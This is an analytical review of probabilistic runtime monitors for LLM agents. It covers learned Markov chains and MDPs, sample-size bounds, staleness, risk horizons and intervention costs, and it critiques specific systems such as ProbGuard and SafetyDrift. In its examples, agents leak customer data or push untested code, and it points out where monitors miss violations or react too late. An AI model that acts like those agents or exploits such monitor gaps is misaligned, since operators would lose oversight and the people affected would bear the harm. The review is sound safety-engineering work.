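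In the paper's example of a learned pattern, after forming a hypothesis about a bug, RepairAgent searches the code in 75% of cases and looks for similar function calls in the other 25%. These percentages describe which tool the agent picks, while the MDP's transition probabilities describe what happens after it picks one. The event log contains the information for both, but the calculated risk depends on whether the model checker uses the observed tool choices or allows any choice.

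AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani reports no measurements of how many failures it predicts, how early it predicts them or how often it raises false alarms. Rechecking the entire model can become slow for complex agents.

A model learned online is unreliable at first because it has few or no counts. If it uses raw frequencies, it also can't include a violation until the agent commits one in deployment. Developers who learn a chain offline can safely record dangerous runs, such as a kitchen fire, in a simulator, and can test the finished monitor before anyone relies on it. An online model keeps changing, so a partial trace that passes now may cause an alarm later.

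Online learning lets the model follow changes in the agent, but it does so slowly if old and new observations have equal weight. Suppose the feedback agent leaked data in 50 of 1,000 visits to a state, and a new LLM then raises the true probability of a leak from 5% to 20%. After 100 more visits with 20 leaks, the estimate is 70/1,100, or 6.4%. Giving recent observations more weight would make the estimate adjust faster, but it would also base each estimate on less data.

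### How many traces are enough

ProbGuard's learning algorithm stops collecting traces according to a rule that Wang and colleagues take from Bazille and colleagues. The rule is meant to produce a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk computed from the learned chain differs from the risk in the true chain by at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the computed risk is within 10 percentage points of the true risk in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole learning process.

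Small errors in the transition probabilities can cause a large error in the computed risk. Bazille and colleagues show this with a three-state chain, which can be adapted to the feedback agent. Suppose that at each step the agent leaks data with probability 0.001, finishes safely with probability 0.001 and otherwise continues working. The two endings are equally likely, so the violation risk is 50%. If the learned chain instead has probability 0.0002 for the leak and 0.0018 for the safe ending, both estimates are off by only 0.08 percentage points, but the computed risk is 10%.

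The conditioning number B measures how much a chain can amplify such errors. The error in the risk is at most B times the largest error in any transition probability. For a state with two successors, ProbGuard's rule requires the number of recorded visits n to satisfy

n ≥ (1.1 B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [¼ − (|½ − p| − ⅔ε)²],

where p is the estimated probability of one of the two transitions. The rule applies to every state, so δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, to keep the total probability of an error below δ.

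Take a chain with eight states, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and a state whose two successors are equally likely. Then:

- 2/ε² is 200;
- δ′ is 0.05/8 = 0.00625, so ln(2/δ′) is about 5.77;
- the square bracket is about 0.246, because p = ½.

The product of these three numbers is about 283. If B is 1, the factor in front is 1.21 and the state needs about 340 visits. If B is 10, the factor is 121 and the state needs about 34,000. The proof in the paper's appendix also divides ε by B, which would raise the 34,000 to about 3.5 million. That seems stricter than necessary, since the B² in the formula already accounts for the amplification.

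Estimating a state's transition probabilities requires visits to that state, and the states that matter most for safety may be rare. If the agent enters a state once in every 50 runs, collecting 340 visits takes about 17,000 runs.

Wang and colleagues report that, for the same ε and δ, their household chains have conditioning numbers between 1 and 481 and need between 530 and 100,000 traces. The figure of 100,000 is hard to reconcile with the formula. With B = 481 and eight states, even the most lopsided transition would need about 20 million visits to its state, so the agent would have to visit that state an average of about 200 times per trace.

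For self-driving cars, B is between 10⁷ and 10⁸. A car's abstract state stays the same from one control cycle to the next with a probability above 99.9%. The probabilities of moving to another state are below 0.001%, so a tiny error in one of them can greatly change the long-run risk. With B = 10⁷ and eight states, the formula requires about 9 × 10¹⁵ visits to a state, which would take 28 million years at ten control cycles per second.

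Wang and colleagues therefore use raw frequencies for cars and accept a narrower guarantee, which requires 185 to 1,016 traces. Bazille and colleagues prove that if the possible transitions are known, smoothing can provide a guarantee for every requirement in CTL, the temporal logic that ProbGuard uses. Raw frequencies are enough for a single property about reaching a failure. No learning method can provide such a guarantee for every LTL requirement.

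The narrower guarantee needs relatively few traces. If every run ends in either a failure or a safe finish, a chain fitted with raw frequencies gives a risk at the start that exactly equals the share of recorded runs that failed, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate that share. A monitor also needs the risk partway through a run, from states that may appear in only a few traces, and an accurate estimate at the start does not guarantee accurate estimates there.

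In the experiments, Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 traces. They acknowledge that this is fewer than required and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data. Their results may show that it is, but the PAC guarantee does not apply to the chains they tested. If each run visits a state once, 30 traces give a 95% interval of about ±18 percentage points for a transition with a probability of 50%. The household traces may contain even less information than their number suggests. The same LLM produced all 30 traces for each task with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, so many could be nearly identical.

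Meeting the requirement would still leave two sources of error. Wang and colleagues note that the guarantee covers sampling error but not error from an inadequate abstraction. If a state combines runs with different risks, more traces only produce a more precise estimate of their average. The guarantee also assumes that the traces come from the same process as the runs the monitor will check. By default, ProbGuard's algorithm samples the agent's inputs uniformly, but real users' inputs are unlikely to be uniformly distributed.

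### When the model goes stale

A learned chain describes a particular combination of LLM, prompt, tools and tasks. If any of these changes, the old probabilities may be wrong, however many traces they came from.

A change in the mix of tasks causes the largest errors when the states are coarse. In the earlier example, "wrote a summary" had an average risk of 15%, because half of the runs had read the customer file (30% risk) and half had not (0%). If 90% of these runs later read the file, the true average rises to 27%, but the chain's estimate stays at 15%. With separate states for the two kinds of run, the 30% and 0% estimates remain correct, and only the probability of reading the customer file needs updating.

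A new LLM can change the behaviour in every state. Cho and colleagues built a single automaton from traces of four LLMs, and it could replay traces of the same four. A stricter test would build the automaton from three LLMs and replay traces of the fourth. When they built a separate automaton for each LLM, the automata had 80–92% of their transitions in common, so some transitions depended on the LLM. Even shared transitions can have different probabilities, for example if one LLM emails a summary outside the company in 2% of cases and another in 20%.

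Cho and colleagues provide some evidence on what carries over from one LLM to another. They trained programs to predict which tasks an agent would fail, using features from the automaton such as how often the agent visited each state. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a program ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance level. The average was 0.877 when the training and test runs came from the same LLM and 0.786 when they came from different LLMs, so about three quarters of the advantage over chance remained. The test covered task failures, not safety violations, and it measured only ranking. A model can rank runs well even if all of its probabilities are far too low, and a monitor with a fixed risk limit would then miss violations.

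Operators can check for such changes by comparing new runs with the chain's predictions. If the chain gives a transition a probability of 5% and it occurs in 12 of the next 100 visits, the difference is probably not due to chance. This check works best for common transitions. A leak that becomes ten times as likely, from one in 10,000 visits to one in 1,000, will probably not appear in the next 100 visits.

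A monitor can also update a chain during a run without relearning its probabilities. *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu, 2025) describes a monitor for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose programs explicitly represent what the agent believes, what it wants to achieve and which goals it is pursuing. Before deployment, analysts write a probabilistic model of the agent, and a tool explores all of its possible behaviours to produce a Markov chain. During the run, the monitor matches the agent's log to this chain, updates the chain to reflect the agent's progress and recomputes the probability of success from that point.

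This avoids rebuilding the chain, which usually takes the most computation, but the monitor does not estimate new probabilities from counts. If the analysts underestimated how often a robot's gripper slips, the slip probability stays too low no matter how often the gripper slips. Farrell and colleagues report no measurements in their three-page abstract. The method also requires a program whose possible behaviours a tool can list in advance, and an LLM's choices do not come from such a program.

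### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A risk figure doesn't show whether it is based on 30 visits to a state or 30,000. To show this difference, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, give every transition a range of probabilities. This produces an interval hidden Markov model, whose signals might be a camera's estimates of a vehicle's position.

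Each range starts out as almost the whole span from 0 to 1, for example from 0.01 to 0.99, and narrows as data arrives. Both ends of the range move towards the observed frequency. If the starting range has the weight of m visits, and a transition then occurs k times in N new visits, each end moves from its old value I to

(m·I + k) / (m + N).

With m = 5, the three methods treat a leak that never occurs as follows. The smoothing column assumes four valid successors.

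| Visits without a leak | Raw frequency | Add-one smoothing | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 2.9% | 14% |
| 300 | 0% | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0.033% | 0.16% |

Skurka and colleagues keep two values of m, a high one for new data that fits the current range and a low one for data that contradicts it, so contradictory data has more influence. This could help when an agent changes, but only early on, because both values grow with every visit. If they start at 5 and 50, they are 1,005 and 1,050 after 1,000 visits and have almost the same effect.

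To estimate the risk of a partial trace, the monitor reports the highest risk under any model whose probabilities fall within the ranges. Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true model is one of these, the reported risk is at least as high as the best estimate anyone could make from the same signals if they knew the true model. The monitor also computes the lowest risk. If the two are far apart, the data is insufficient for a precise estimate, and the learning program samples more runs from the parts of the model that the trace passed through. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states.

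Skurka and colleagues compared the interval model with ordinary hidden Markov models learned from raw frequencies. In a simulation where one robot tracks another, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, while the interval model almost never did. Most of the underestimates were small, but some were large in an artificial test that the team designed to contain very rarely visited regions, where a safety monitor would most need to be accurate.

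In the robot simulation, this caution reduced the share of dangerous traces that the monitor missed from 76% to 71% but raised the false alarm rate from 17% to 21%, averaged over all risk limits from 0 to 1. Computing a risk also took longer, at 20 milliseconds instead of 1.8 in a larger version of the simulation, although that is still short compared with a typical LLM call.

Like smoothing, the method requires a list of the possible states and transitions. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the variables that define the states, the guarantees no longer applied, and in a snakes-and-ladders game the interval model underestimated some risks. In the two largest airport simulations, every monitor that finished learning was far from the ideal one.

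None of these experiments involved LLM agents. The learning program also relies on a simulator that can produce more runs from an uncertain region with little computation. To get more runs from an LLM agent, developers would have to restart it from saved situations, with the same files and message history, and pay for new LLM calls each time.

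## Computing the risk of a violation

A learned chain gives the probability of each single step, such as the probability that the agent writes a summary after reading a file. The monitor has to use these to compute the probability that the run will reach a violation, either at any later point or within the next few steps.

### What a predictive monitor estimates

The definition of a predictive monitor by Alamdari and colleagues covers this quantity without assuming a particular model. Given the history up to step t, the monitor returns

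Pr[(v_t, v_{t+1}, …, v_{t+k}) ∈ π],

where v_t is the verdict at step t and k is the number of further steps. For violations, the pattern π contains every sequence of verdicts in which "violated" appears at least once.

Their experiments use k = 3. In their formula for sampling several steps ahead, the LLM receives no new input after the first step. If it calls a tool to open a file, it continues without the file's contents. Recorded traces include the results of tool calls, so a chain learned from them doesn't have this problem.

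This probability concerns the future, while the bound that Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute for faulty detectors covers the actions so far and the one the agent now proposes. Their monitor compares that bound with a threshold to decide whether to allow the proposed action.

### Solving for the risk

Suppose developers have learned the following chain for the feedback agent (the numbers are invented). "Stay" means the agent's action leaves its state unchanged.

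| Current state | Stay | Read the customer file | Send customer data outside | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing sensitive read | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| File read | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Sending customer data outside leads to the absorbing state *leaked*, where the risk is 1. Finishing leads to another absorbing state, *finished*, where the risk is 0. In every other state s, the risk r(s) is the average of the risks in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

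r(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · r(s′).

For the state "file read", this gives

r = 0.6r + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0,

so 0.4r = 0.1 and r = 0.25. The agent leaves this state with probability 0.4 per step, and a quarter of those exits are leaks. For the state "nothing sensitive read", the equation is

r = 0.5r + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0,

which gives r = 0.15. Reading the file therefore raises the risk from 15% to 25%.

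The equations can have more than one solution. If a harmless state leads only back to itself, its equation is r = r, which any number satisfies. The correct risk is the smallest non-negative solution, which is 0 in this case.

With more states, it is convenient to write the equations as matrices. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) gives the standard form. The matrix Q contains the probabilities of moving between transient (non-absorbing) states, and R contains those of moving from transient to absorbing states. The fundamental matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹ then gives the expected number of steps the chain spends in each transient state, and the product NR gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state. In the example,

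N = [2, 1.5; 0, 2.5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. An agent that has read nothing sensitive will spend an average of 2 steps in that state and 1.5 in "file read". Each of those 1.5 steps carries a 10% risk of a leak, which again gives 0.15. SafetyDrift uses this method, while ProbGuard passes its chain to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.

ProbGuard's requirement has the form AG ¬unsafe, which means that no possible execution ever reaches an unsafe state. This is false for the feedback agent from the start, because a leak is possible. Wang and colleagues therefore drop the A ("on all executions") and compute the probability that a random execution satisfies G ¬unsafe. This probability is 0.85 before the agent reads the file and 0.75 afterwards. ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the agent has read the file if the threshold θ is 0.8, and before the agent has done anything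 if θ is 0.9.

In one driving scenario from Wang and colleagues, a difficult left turn, a slow-moving car has a collision risk of 47.15% when no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, and 56.78% when a vehicle with priority is ahead. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two situations, but a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7 does not. Wang and colleagues call these probabilities well calibrated, which would mean that about 47 of 100 cars in the first situation go on to collide, but they do not report a comparison of predicted risks with observed collision rates.

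### A limit on the number of steps

The risk within h steps follows from a similar calculation. With no steps left, the risk r₀ is 1 in a violation state and 0 everywhere else. Each further step averages over the previous results:

r_h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · r_{h−1}(s′).

An agent that has read the file leaks in the first step with probability 0.1, in the second with probability 0.6 × 0.1, and so on. The probability that it leaks within h steps is the sum of these terms, 0.25(1 − 0.6ʰ), which is about 0.23 for h = 5.

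| Steps ahead | Risk with nothing sensitive read | Risk with the file read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 3% | 16% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 24.8% |
| No limit | 15% | 25% |

The operator has to choose the horizon (the number of steps the monitor looks ahead) and the risk limit together. With a risk limit of 20%, a monitor with a five-step horizon intervenes once the agent has read the file, but one with a three-step horizon never intervenes. A short horizon can still be useful if the operator lowers the limit, although a one-step horizon gives no warning before the agent reads the file.

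A low risk within five steps doesn't mean that the agent will succeed. Starting from "nothing sensitive read", the feedback agent leaks within five steps with probability 11% and finishes safely with probability 72%. In the remaining 17% of cases, it is still working. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* calls the probability of success within d steps the d-step reliability, so the agent's 5-step reliability is 72%. Without a step limit, its probability of success is 85%.

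### A chain with only one ending

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that the probability of eventually reaching a violation is 100% from every state in SafetyDrift's chain. They conclude that every agent will violate safety if it runs indefinitely without supervision.

The feedback agent's chain gives the same result if we remove the state *finished* and rescale the remaining probabilities in each row to add up to 1. In the state "file read", the agent then stays with probability 0.6/0.7, or 86%, and leaks with probability 14%. Because a leak is now the only way to leave that state, the eventual risk rises from 25% to 100%, even though the agent itself has not changed.

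SafetyDrift's chain has no "finished" state either. Its only absorbing state is "violated", and the published transition matrix has a path there from every other level. As in the earlier two-state chain, a violation is therefore certain eventually, even if each step is very unlikely to cause one. *The 4/δ Bound* makes the opposite outcome certain. It models a loop in which an LLM revises its work until a verifier accepts it, with "verified" as the final absorbing state, so eventual success is guaranteed by construction.

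Of SafetyDrift's 357 recorded runs, 171 ended without a violation. In code debugging, only 2 of 67 runs contained a violation. A chain fitted to those 67 runs in the same way would still assign probability 1 to an eventual violation from any state where the chain can end only in a violation.

Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the result to monotonicity, the rule that data exposure and tool power never decrease. But that rule doesn't force either to increase. An agent that only reads public web pages obeys it without coming closer to a violation.

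They note in their discussion, however, that agents stop when they complete their tasks, so the relevant figure is the risk within the expected length of the task. Under the published matrix, an agent at the "safe" level has about a 44% risk of a violation within eight steps, roughly the average length of a run, and about 85% within 25 steps, the length of the longest run. Violations occurred in 52% of the recorded runs, which is much closer to 44% than to 100%.

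A step limit only partly solves the problem, because a chain without a "finished" state still has the agent working through every step. Removing that state from the feedback agent's chain raises its five-step risk after reading the file from 23% to 54%. The size of this error in SafetyDrift probably depends on the type of task. All 100 of its research and communication runs contained a violation, so there were no safe endings to leave out. In data handling, 20 of 100 runs ended safely, so the five-step risks there may be too high.

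The remedy is to count endings as transitions. In TraceToChain, the program in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, each completed run adds one transition to the success or failure state. If a recording stops before the outcome is known, the program counts the recorded steps but adds no transition to either state.

The same question applies to ProbGuard's stove example, because its three predicates don't record whether the task is over. If the states they define were the only ones and each had a path to the violation, the risk without a step limit would be 100% from every state. ProbGuard's driving model has a possible safe ending, since its predicates include whether the car has reached its destination.

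### Why pooled tasks reverse the order

SafetyDrift's five-step risks vary greatly between types of task.

| Type of task | Runs with a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | mild 85.1%, elevated 96.9% |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56–67% from any level |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | under 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | under 5% from any level |
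| All tasks together | 186 of 357 | mild 46.3%, critical 29.5% |

In the last row, an agent at the "mild" level surprisingly has a higher risk than one at the "critical" level. In the pooled matrix, an agent at "mild" moves directly to "violated" in 13% of steps, while an agent at "critical" does so in only 7% and otherwise stays at "critical".

Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that the two levels occur in different mixes of tasks. Visits to "mild" come disproportionately from communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, while visits to "critical" come from all four types. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this reverses the order. Suppose that the risk in communication tasks is 85% at "mild" and 95% at "critical", and that in technical tasks it is 2% and 4%. "Critical" is more dangerous in both. But if communication tasks account for half of the visits to "mild"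 and only a quarter of the visits to "critical", the averages are

- mild: 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 2% = 43.5%;
- critical: 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 4% = 26.75%.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The pooled figures are correct averages for these runs, but they are misleading for an agent whose task is known. They would also change if the company gave its agents more debugging work.

Dhodapkar and Pishori write that with separate chains, higher levels have higher risks, as expected. They call a state a "point of no return" if its five-step risk exceeds 85%. In communication tasks, "mild" and "elevated" meet this definition. Their table doesn't list "critical" for these tasks, perhaps because few communication runs reached it. The name "point of no return" is stronger than the definition, since an operator can still stop an agent in such a state. The risk for "mild" is 85.1%, so a slightly different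 set of traces could have put it below the cutoff.

With a separate chain for each task category, the risk estimate depends on classifying the task correctly. If the monitor mistakes a communication task for system administration, its estimate at "mild" drops from 85% to under 5%. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest that a text classifier or a keyword search could identify the category from the task description, but they leave the effect of misclassification to future work.

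### Best and worst choices

AgentGuard and TriCEGAR learn an MDP instead of a Markov chain, so the violation risk depends on which tools the model checker assumes the agent will choose.

Consider a coding agent that is about to push its changes, which means uploading them to the company's live system. The policy forbids breaking that system. If the agent runs the tests first, the risk of a violation is 0.02. If it pushes directly, the risk is 0.4. A model checker can calculate two extremes:

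- P_min, the lowest risk that any way of choosing can achieve, is 0.02;
- P_max, the highest, is 0.4.

Suppose the traces show that the agent pushes directly 75% of the time. Its actual risk is then

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.305.

For longer runs, the calculation repeats this comparison in every state. P_max satisfies the equation

P_max(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P_max(s′),

and P_min satisfies the same equation with a minimum. As Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, point out, a policy that always picks the same action in the same state is enough to reach these extremes. ("Policy" here means a rule for choosing actions, not a safety requirement.) With the observed 75% and 25% instead, the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain that gives the actual risk.

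Koohestani and colleagues propose that TriCEGAR could issue a warning when P_min of failure exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 20%, it would issue no warning about the coding agent, because P_min is only 2%. That figure is the risk if the agent tests its code first, which it usually doesn't. Koohestani and colleagues describe both bounds as conservative risk indicators, but for failures only P_max is conservative.

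A warning based on P_min means that, according to the model, failure is likely whatever the agent does next, so advice to choose a different tool will not be enough. If only P_max exceeds the limit, better choices can still keep the agent safe.

Two of AgentGuard's queries for RepairAgent are similarly optimistic. Koohestani computes the maximum probability of a successful fix (P_max) and the minimum expected number of cycles (E_min), both of which assume the most favourable choices. A very high E_min would be a serious sign, since even the fastest strategy would take that long. But an agent that wastes hours in a loop can have a low E_min if there is a quick way out that it never takes.

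AgentGuard's third query, which computes the maximum probability that the agent never attempts a fix, has the opposite problem. If RepairAgent can always use a different tool, such as another code search, this maximum is 1, even if it attempts a fix in every run. Computing the same probability with the observed tool choices would be more informative.

The worst case is more useful when nobody knows which LLM will choose the actions. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) calculates the highest risk within T steps for any agent that uses only permitted actions. The model has absorbing unsafe states and a safe absorbing state, which the agent enters through a HALT action that hands control to a person. A filter, or shield, lists the permitted actions in each state, always including HALT. The calculation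 works backwards from the end of the task, taking the most dangerous permitted action at every step. To allow for estimation error, it assumes the least favourable transition probabilities compatible with the logs.

If the bound is above the risk limit, an algorithm removes actions one at a time, starting with those whose removal reduces risk most for the least loss of usefulness. For the coding agent, it could prohibit direct pushes, reducing the worst-case risk from 0.4 to 0.02. In a file-system sandbox, Baheri and Wei tested one filter with seven agents, six of them built on open-weight LLMs, and recorded no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs.

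Their bound remains valid when developers replace the LLM, provided that the environment responds to a given action the same way regardless of which LLM takes it. This assumption is reasonable for deleting a file, as long as the model distinguishes protected folders from others. It is less reasonable for the feedback agent's emails, because the LLM writes the summary and so determines whether it contains names. For the assumption to hold there, the state would have to record whether names are present.

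Worst-case risks can also be very high. In the earlier MDP for the feedback agent, each outside email leaked customer data with probability 0.3, so an agent that sends ten such emails has a 97% risk of a leak. To keep the worst case below 20%, the filter would have to prohibit all outside email, including the harmless report.

### Rules with deadlines

A plain reachability calculation covers rules about states the agent must never enter. Some rules instead require a response within a certain time, such as moving off after the light turns green. Wang and colleagues write these as

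G(trigger ⇒ F_[0,K] response),

which means that whenever the trigger occurs, the response must follow within K time steps. ProbGuard converts a rule of this kind into an ordinary reachability problem by adding a countdown automaton, a small state machine with the following states:

- *idle*, when no response is due;
- *wait(K)*, *wait(K − 1)*, and so on down to *wait(0)*, while the countdown is running;
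- *viol*, an absorbing state for a missed deadline.

When the trigger occurs without an immediate response, the automaton moves from *idle* to *wait(K)*. Each step without a response reduces the count by one, and a response returns the automaton to *idle*. If the automaton is in *wait(0)* and the next step has no response, it moves to *viol*. One countdown is enough even if the trigger occurs again during the countdown, because the first deadline is the earliest and one response satisfies all the pending requirements.

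For the green-light rule, K is 100 control cycles, so the automaton has 101 waiting states, or 103 states including *idle* and *viol*. The program combines these with the learned chain, so each state of the new chain is a pair such as "green light, road clear, car stationary" and *wait(40)*. The rule's four predicates allow up to 16 states in the learned chain, and therefore up to 1,648 pairs. The larger chain needs no additional traces, because the learned chain's next state determines the automaton's next state.

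The countdown allows the risk to rise while the car waits. Suppose that a stationary car at a clear green light has a 3% chance of starting to move in each cycle. With i cycles left, its risk of missing the deadline is 0.97ⁱ, which is 5% with 100 cycles left, 22% with 50 and 74% with 10. If θ = 0.3, the risk limit is 70% and the monitor intervenes with 11 cycles left, or about one second. If θ = 0.7, it intervenes with 39 cycles left.

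The 3% stays constant, however, because the learned chain doesn't track how long the car has been waiting. In reality, a car that hasn't moved after nine seconds may well be stuck, for example because its software has misread the light. The chain would then underestimate the risk towards the end of the countdown.

The automaton's definition also appears to allow one step too many. If no response follows a trigger, the automaton is in *wait(0)* at the deadline, exactly K steps later, but it still accepts a response in the next step. This extends the green-light rule's deadline from 10 to 10.1 seconds. ProbGuard's rule for an emergency stop at a red light has K = 2, so its deadline increases from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

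### The cost of each check

The monitor has to compute the risk before the agent's next action, preferably without delaying it. In ProbGuard's household experiments, each decision required a call to the model checker that took 430 milliseconds on average. Determining the abstract state took 0.07 milliseconds, and input and output took another 0.6 milliseconds. Solving a few dozen linear equations normally takes far less time than the model checker call did, so most of the call was probably the overhead of running a general-purpose model checker.

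Since ProbGuard's chain doesn't change during deployment, the program can calculate the risk for every state in advance and store the results. With this cache, a check takes 5–8 milliseconds for the smallest models, 13 milliseconds for 8 states, 28 for 16 and under 50 for 32. Wang and colleagues describe the lookup as constant-time, but these times grow almost in proportion to the number of states, so some other part of the check must depend on the size of the model.

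SafetyDrift also uses a precomputed table, with one risk for each combination of risk level and task category. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that a complete check takes less than 0.001 milliseconds. This can only apply to the 85% of steps that fixed rules classify, because the other 15% need an LLM. A similar LLM judge in their experiments took 588 milliseconds per step. If the classification takes about as long, the average check takes roughly 88 milliseconds.

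AgentGuard and TriCEGAR update their models while the agent is working, so they cannot rely on a permanent table. They rerun the model checker periodically instead, and between runs the monitor must use slightly outdated risks. Sampling from the LLM takes even more computation. For example, a monitor that samples ten continuations of three steps each needs 30 additional LLM outputs for every step the agent takes.

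A delay of 50 milliseconds is unimportant for most LLM agents, since the LLM usually takes much longer to choose its next action. But in the driving simulator, ProbGuard's check took about 101 milliseconds, which is as long as an entire control cycle. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest running it only once every ten cycles, or about once per second. That is frequent enough for a ten-second deadline, but the 0.2 seconds allowed for an emergency stop can begin and end between two checks, so the monitor has to detect the danger before that countdown starts.

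## When the monitor intervenes: warnings, false alarms and lost tasks

When the violation risk exceeds the risk limit, ProbGuard and SafetyDrift offer similar interventions:

- stopping the run or blocking the next action;
- adding a warning to the agent's prompt;
- asking a person to approve the next step;
- carrying out or suggesting a safer action, such as slowing down a car.

ProbGuard's warning gives the LLM the current abstract state and the reason for the alarm. The LLM then plans its next action again.

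Stopping the agent is not always the safest option. If the household agent has gone to fetch a parcel with the stove on, stopping it in the hallway leaves the stove on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of ProbGuard's interventions guarantees safe behaviour afterwards. Interventions also make the chain less accurate, because it describes an uninterrupted agent. After a warning, the feedback agent might leave out the customer data or look for another way to send it, and the learned probabilities don't account for either reaction.

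### When an interruption is worth its cost

Suppose a violation costs V, an interruption costs C, and interrupting always prevents the violation. If the risk is r, doing nothing costs rV on average and interrupting costs C. The monitor should therefore intervene when

r · V > C, or equivalently r > C/V.

If a leak costs the company $10,000 and an interruption costs $500, the risk limit should be 5%. In the chain from the previous section, the feedback agent has a 15% risk before it reads anything, so a monitor with this limit would stop it before its first action.

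Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, developed a fuller cost model for business processes such as tax collection and credit card payments. The intervention itself costs c. A needless intervention costs a further n, since a bank that blocks a legitimate card may lose the customer. Finally, an intervention may avert only a share e of the harm. This gives four possible costs:

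| | Run would have ended in a violation | Run would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor intervenes | c + (1 − e)V | c + n |
| Monitor does nothing | V | 0 |

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), which uses the same kind of model, notes that for many applications a comparison between the costs of the intervention and the bad outcome is not enough. Weighting the two columns by r and 1 − r shows that intervening is cheaper when

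r > (c + n) / (eV + n).

For the feedback agent, with V still at $10,000, the figures might look like this (all costs and shares are invented):

| Intervention | Cost (c) | Extra cost if needless (n) | Harm averted (e) | Worthwhile above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | $0 | $500 | 100% | 4.8% |
| Ask a person | $20 | $0 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Warn the agent | $1 | $50 | 65% | 0.8% |

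When several interventions are worthwhile, the operator wants the one that saves the most. After the agent has read the customer file, its risk is 25%, and asking a person saves $2,230 on average, stopping saves $2,125 and warning saves about $1,590. Above a risk of 32%, stopping saves the most.

The costs can also change during a run, in ways that can favour early alarms. In an example from Teinemaa and colleagues, a social security office looks for people who keep receiving unemployment benefits after finding a job. The office rarely recovers money it has already paid, so each month's delay reduces the loss it can still prevent. Railway repairs become more expensive as they become more urgent.

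However, an agent's monitor can often wait safely before intervening. If the feedback agent's next action is to write a summary inside the company, that action cannot leak anything, and the monitor may be able to see whether the finished summary contains names. The cost rule only compares intervening now with never intervening, so following it can mean interrupting the agent when it would be better to wait one more step.

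The rule also requires calibrated risks, meaning risk figures that match how often violations occur. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dhodapkar and Pishori report comparing their risk figures with observed violation rates. Without calibrated risks, an operator can still try several limits on recorded runs and choose the one with the lowest cost, as Teinemaa and colleagues do. This works even if every risk figure is twice as high as it should be, provided future runs resemble the recorded ones.

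### ProbGuard's warnings in driving

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in seven simulated driving scenarios involving traffic violations or collisions. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, controlled the car. These results show how the method works on a system that is not an LLM agent.

With θ = 0.3 (a risk limit of 70%), ProbGuard warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation and raised no false alarms. The earliest warning that Wang and colleagues report came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but it required θ = 0.7, and at that setting ProbGuard also flagged every safe scenario. At θ = 0.5, it flagged 75% of them.

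The 38.66 seconds are therefore not evidence of foresight. An alarm that sounded at the start of every drive would give an even longer warning and be just as uninformative. The results at θ = 0.3 are more meaningful but vary widely. At 50 km/h, a car travels 220 metres in 15.84 seconds, which leaves plenty of room to brake, but only 14 centimetres in 0.01 seconds, which is too little. Seven scenarios are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

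### ProbGuard's interventions in the household

The household experiments did use an LLM agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent carried out simulated tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark, which include hazards such as running a microwave with a fork inside. When the risk exceeded the limit, ProbGuard either stopped the run or prompted the agent to reconsider.

| Intervention | Risk limit | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs with random cancellation |
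|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.63% | 59.38% | not applicable |
| Stop | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| Stop | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
| Stop | 10% (θ = 0.9) | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Re-prompt | 10% (θ = 0.9) | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

The last column, calculated for comparison, shows what would happen if a program cancelled runs at random before they began, just often enough to match ProbGuard's share of completed tasks. Unsafe and completed runs would then fall by the same proportion.

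At the strictest limit, stopping the agent reduced the share of unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, a fall of 38 percentage points. Cancelling runs at random, with the same loss of completed tasks, would have reduced it by 33.5 points. ProbGuard distinguishes dangerous runs from safe ones, but at this limit most of the reduction comes from the agent completing very few tasks.

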